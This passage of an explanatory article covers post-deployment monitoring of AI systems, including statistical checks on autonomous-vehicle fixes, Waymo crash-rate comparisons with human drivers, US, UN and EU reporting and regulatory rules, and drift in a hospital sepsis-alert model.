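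The National Academies committee gives the example of cars encountering a new kind of vehicle, which requires the developer to collect training and test data for it, retrain the perception system and change the planner's response. Dietterich suggests that an AI system might prepare some of the training data itself or add a new hazard area to the path planner, though some problems will require people to redesign the whole system.

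One recorded scene can also produce many test cases. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a method that alters the movements of nearby vehicles in a real recording to find versions in which the car does badly. The altered scenes led to 376 percent more collisions than the originals. Retraining on the altered scenes reduced collisions, but they still occurred in 17.7 percent of cases. This figure can't be used to predict a crash rate in traffic, because the search deliberately picks difficult scenes.

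### Indicators tied to a safety case

UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products, connects field data to the safety case. It calls for safety performance indicators, each pairing a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, a particular claim in the safety case is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a safety case claims that cars detect a school bus's extended stop arm too late in at most one in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet has five late detections in 10,000 encounters, the claim is probably false, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce five or more only about 0.4 percent of the time. The developer must repair the system or find another argument for its safety. A general performance measure, such as average braking force, could get worse without showing which part of the safety case had failed.

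The indicators cover only the claims written down in the safety case, just as a specification monitor covers only its written rules.

### Did the fix work?

Suppose a fleet has 10 events of one kind in the million miles before an update and 4 in the million miles after it. That looks like a 60 percent improvement. But if the update did nothing, each of the 14 events was equally likely to fall in either period, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that at most four fall in the second period is

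(1 + 14 + 91 + 364 + 1,001) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 1,471 ÷ 16,384,

or about 9 percent. With 3 events after the update instead of 4, the chance would be 4.6 percent. With ten times as much driving and the same proportions, 100 events before and 40 after, it would be less than one in a million.

Even the 9 percent figure is too favourable to the fix if a bad spell prompted it. If 100 kinds of failure each average five events per million miles, about three of them will reach 10 or more by chance in any given million miles. If the developer responds with three updates that do nothing, those counts will probably drop back to around five, and all three updates will look successful. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Engineers can reduce the problem by comparing the results with an earlier period that excludes the events that prompted the fix.

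Events can also cluster. Three Waymo cars entered coned-off lanes on the same stretch of freeway near Burlingame, so these events provide less evidence about the failure rate than three similar events in different cities would.

A more reliable test would install the update on a random half of the fleet and compare the halves over the same weeks. This controls for weather, traffic and regression to the mean. But it leaves half the cars with a known fault, which is hard to justify if the fault can injure someone. A company that checks the results every week would also need a sequential test, because repeated checks make it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for success.

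### Counting encounters instead of miles

When a failure happens only in a rare situation, its rate should be measured per encounter with that situation rather than per mile. Suppose the events in the last example are illegal passes of stopped school buses, and the update came just before the summer holidays. In the first million miles, the cars met 2,000 stopped buses and passed 10 of them, or 0.5 percent. In the second million, they met only 500 and passed four, or 0.8 percent. The rate per encounter rose by 60 percent even though the rate per mile fell by 60 percent.

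A summer with few or no reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's school-bus fix works. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that NHTSA is examining whether the fix is effective.

A car's software can count an encounter with a bus only if it recognises the bus. If it misses 50 buses and the car passes them all, its log may contain neither the encounters nor the violations. Developers can check the log against an independent source, such as cameras on the buses or people who review random recordings.

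### Driverless cars and human drivers

For crashes in general, the rate per mile is a reasonable measure. The best recent comparison is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organization. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

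Matching the two sets of crashes took most of the work. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* puts the total at 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases where a person was driving, and reports where no crash had occurred, which left 736 crashes across all companies. They judged from the written descriptions that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 22 percent of these crashes.

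Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. The cars drove about 50 million miles, so they crashed 1.28 times per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If the human rate is accurate and the crashes were independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 percent, allowing only for chance. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, and Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often.

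The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count is an obvious weakness, but a modest error wouldn't reverse the result. Human drivers would have had about 203 crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 driverless Waymo crashes to erase the difference. Underreporting biases the comparison against Waymo. IIHS says that people fail to report about half of all crashes, whereas companies are more likely to report everything that qualifies.

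The average also hides differences between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, though the sample there was small. The comparison group includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so the study doesn't show that the cars match a competent, attentive driver, which is closer to the standard in the new UN rules. The data also end before the 2025 software release that led to the school-bus violations.

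Waymo's own results are similar. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles, used human benchmarks matched by location, road type and vehicle type. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* gives the company's figures through March 2026, which show 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over more than 220 million miles. Waymo puts the second reduction at 45 crashes, which implies about 48 expected and three observed. The reduction is large, but its exact size depends on very few crashes.

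Deaths alone are even harder to compare. US traffic has a little over one death per 100 million miles. If that rate is taken as 1.2, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its own rate was no higher. If one death occurred, it would need nearly 400 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, using many versions of its software.

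IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer on a limited scale but says the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". IIHS could not calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues add that researchers can't keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

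### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still perform very poorly in one rare condition. Suppose that during those 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had also met 2,000 closed freeway lanes, entered 1 percent of them, and crashed in two of those 20 entries. The total would rise from 64 crashes to 66, and the overall reduction would be 67 percent instead of 68. But if human drivers entered only one closed lane in 10,000, the cars would be 100 times as likely to make this mistake.

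The real entries near Burlingame caused no collisions, so they would not affect a crash rate, but California had good reason to act on them without waiting for a crash.

Driverless cars are especially prone to this pattern because a whole fleet can run the same software. Unlike one person's misreading of a road closure, a flaw in a shared perception system can affect every car that meets similar cones. A large fleet also meets rare situations often. EVwire reports that Waymo drives four million miles a week, so a situation that occurs once per million miles would come up about four times a week. That scale also makes failures faster to find, and one successful update can correct every car.

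### What companies must report in the United States

Federal crash reporting captures only part of this evidence. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires named manufacturers and operators to report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026).

Companies have five days to report a driverless-system crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag, requires a tow truck or hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, except that needing a tow truck is not enough on its own to require a report. Companies must report less serious driverless crashes by the middle of the following month if they caused property damage and meet certain conditions, such as expected damage above $1,000.

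These criteria don't cover a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone, or a pedestrian who jumps out of a car's way. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It also declined to collect total mileage. The agency says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. Companies still have a separate legal duty to report safety defects.

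IIHS (2026) had asked the agency for monthly mileage by location, one up-to-date record per crash and an end to the redaction of entire crash descriptions. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amended order for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting. NHTSA kept the order as it was and said it planned to turn it into a regulation. Its approach is defensible for spotting individual defects, but without mileage or encounter counts, outsiders can't tell whether an increase in reports reflects worse driving or more driving.

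### UN rules and ISO/PAS 8800

The UN rules were not yet in force in December 2026. They require a safety case and a safety management system in addition to monitoring after release, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The management system must cover the driving system's entire life cycle, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*.

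On 30 July, after the vote in June, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in its 1958 vehicle agreement of draft Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is late January 2027. The United States is not a party to the agreement.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on training data, testing, safety arguments and measures during operation. It can help a developer organise field monitoring, but it creates no legal duty by itself.

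### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and robust throughout their life, including when errors, faults or inconsistencies arise in the system or its surroundings. Article 72 requires providers of these systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data after release. Neither article had much practical force in December 2026.

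In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that includes Article 15, citing delays in the technical standards that companies need for compliance. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), that part will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

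Article 72 still applies from 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms. But those sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 72 probably has little to apply to until they take effect. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. If a developer retrains a model every few months, whether it stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

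The two articles don't directly bind makers of ordinary road vehicles, because the Act leaves those vehicles to separate approval law. The July amendment made a similar change for machinery, which includes many industrial robots, but medical devices remain covered.

### Drift in a hospital

Monitoring has to continue after release because a model can become unreliable when conditions change. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes a case at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a model from the health-records company Epic Systems to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the model was raising false alerts because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed which patients the hospital treated, so staff switched it off.

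A separate study of 24 US hospitals, by Wong and colleagues (2021), found that total sepsis alerts rose by about 40 percent early in the pandemic while the number of patients fell by about a third, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. The alert count showed that something had changed, but not that the extra alerts were wrong, since many COVID-19 patients were severely ill. To find out whether they were wrong, hospitals had to compare the alerts with later diagnoses.

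Retraining can correct such drift, but it changes a product that a regulator may already have assessed. Under a law from December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan for AI that it regulates as a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If it follows the approved plan, it can release those changes without a new application.

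For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients if the new version misses no more sepsis cases than the old one at any test hospital. Extending the model from adults to children would normally fall outside that plan and need a new review. Such a plan works best for changes the manufacturer can foresee. A plan written in 2019 would probably not have covered a pandemic, and the hospital would still have needed someone watching the alerts who had the authority to turn the model off.
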